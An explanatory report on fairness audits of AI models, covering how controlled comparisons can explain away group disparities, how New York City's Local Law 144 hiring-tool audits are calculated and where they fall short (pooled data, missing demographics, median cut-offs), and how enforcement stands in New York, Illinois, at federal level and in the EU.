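Suppose a medical model estimates each patient's risk as well as the available information allows, and flags anyone at 50% or above. In group A, half the patients have a 90% risk and half have a 10% risk. In group B, half have a 60% risk and half have a 40% risk. Half of each group is ill, but the model detects 90% of the ill patients in A and only 60% in B, because B has more borderline cases. More training on the same inputs wouldn't close this gap, but adding a modality that helped distinguish B's ill patients from its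 healthy ones might.

Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled comparison. The auditor reweights the whole test population so that it has the same mix of some variable as the group does, then subtracts the reweighted performance from the group's own. If nothing remains, that variable explains the difference. Choosing the variable requires an assumption about how the data arose:

- If the groups have different inputs but the same inputs imply the same risk in both, controlling for the inputs explains the difference.
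- If the groups differ only in how common the condition is, controlling for the true label explains it, as long as the model doesn't use group membership.
- If the same inputs imply different risks in different groups, neither control is enough.

When the test data don't represent the population, even a controlled comparison can be invalid unless the auditor knows how the sample went wrong.

A difference between groups can be explained and still be the developer's fault. Suppose a moderation system wrongly flags 12% of harmless screenshots from every group because its developer included few screenshots in the training data. Controlling for input type would fully explain why a group that posts many screenshots is wrongly flagged more often, but it would do the same if screenshots were unavoidably hard to classify. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a difference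 caused by poor model fit from one that would remain in the best possible model.

The problem is worse when the inputs reveal the group, as photographs and voices often do. Few people in one group then have inputs similar to those of anyone in the other, and an audit that controls for the inputs can attribute almost any gap between the groups to differences in the inputs.

This lets a developer manipulate an audit by trying different strata until the gap disappears. The best defence is to choose the strata in advance, give a causal reason for each, and report the pooled gap alongside the gap within strata. A developer who picks a convenient stratum then has to report, for example, a pooled gap of 5 points, a gap within strata of zero and a composition effect of 5 points. Readers can ask why one group is more often in the stratum with more errors, and whether the developer could change that.

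Strata fixed in advance may still be the wrong ones, and a developer can leave out a stratum that would reveal harm. An independent search for subgroups, with the results confirmed on fresh data, can partly check for both problems.

### What New York's audits require

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers to obtain an independent audit of certain automated hiring tools every year and publish a summary. The audit must report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, but the law sets no minimum ratio. For tools that select applicants, the impact ratio is a category's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any category. For tools that score applicants, the calculation is the same but replaces the selection rate with the share of a category scoring above the sample median.

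An employer's cut-off can be far from the median. The earlier screen with a standardised gap of 0.14 has a ratio of 0.89 at the median but 0.77 when it selects the top 10% of men. The published audit would therefore show 0.89 for a screen that fails the four-fifths rule at that stricter cut-off.

The city's rules also allow an audit to pool data from several employers. An employer may rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The rules don't require results for each employer, so Simpson's paradox can affect the published ratio. In this invented example, two employers use the same tool:

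| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 120 of 200 (60%) | 360 of 800 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Employer Y | 160 of 800 (20%) | 24 of 200 (12%) | 0.60 |
| Pooled | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 384 of 1,000 (38%) | 1.37 |

Women do worse than men at both employers, but the pooled audit, which both employers could publish, would report an impact ratio of 1.00 for women and 0.73 for men.

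For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue probably included results from the same analyses. The rules allow test data when there is too little real data, and at least one auditor used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores.

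Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, and 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing information could matter. If x applicants are missing this information and all of them belong to one group, that group's selection rate lies between these limits:

selected ÷ (applied + x) and (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x)

The city's own sample audit lists 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants as selected, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants. It also lists 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, depending on how many of them were selected. Across the real audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing demographic data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on the same assumption. The figure falls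 to 28% on the more realistic assumption that these applicants have the same demographic mix as the rest.

Auditors may also leave out the impact ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data, though they still have to report its size and selection rate. *Null Compliance* (2024) uses the term "disparate impact audit" instead of the law's "bias audit" because the audits measure only one kind of bias and cover only race and gender. The audits don't have to include error rates, unimodal gaps or results for applicants without a photograph. A video-interview tool could therefore comply without anyone measuring what the video contributes.

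The law's definition of a covered tool leaves another gap for multimodal systems. A score is covered only if an employer uses it alone, weights it more than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If a recruiter sees separate text and video scores and gives them equal weight, each might fall outside the definition, even though a single fused score used alone would be covered.

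### Enforcement

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among 32 companies, the Comptroller's team found 17 cases of potential non-compliance where the city had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The city agency has promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI conducts bias audits under the law, including the ones with the duplicated HireVue results.

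New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) calls for a study of how algorithmic tools, including automated hiring tools, affect employees. By contrast, Illinois's human rights law has since January 2026 prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of AI use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

Federal enforcement has moved in the other direction. An executive order of April 2025 directed US agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, and the EEOC has since proposed withdrawing the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Applicants can still sue under Title VII over practices with an unjustified disparate impact, so employers have a reason to measure selection rates even if a federal investigation has become less likely.

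The EU's AI Act treats recruitment systems as high-risk and requires their providers to examine training and test data for possible biases, but it sets no numerical limit on gaps between groups. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so the start date depends on the final amendment.
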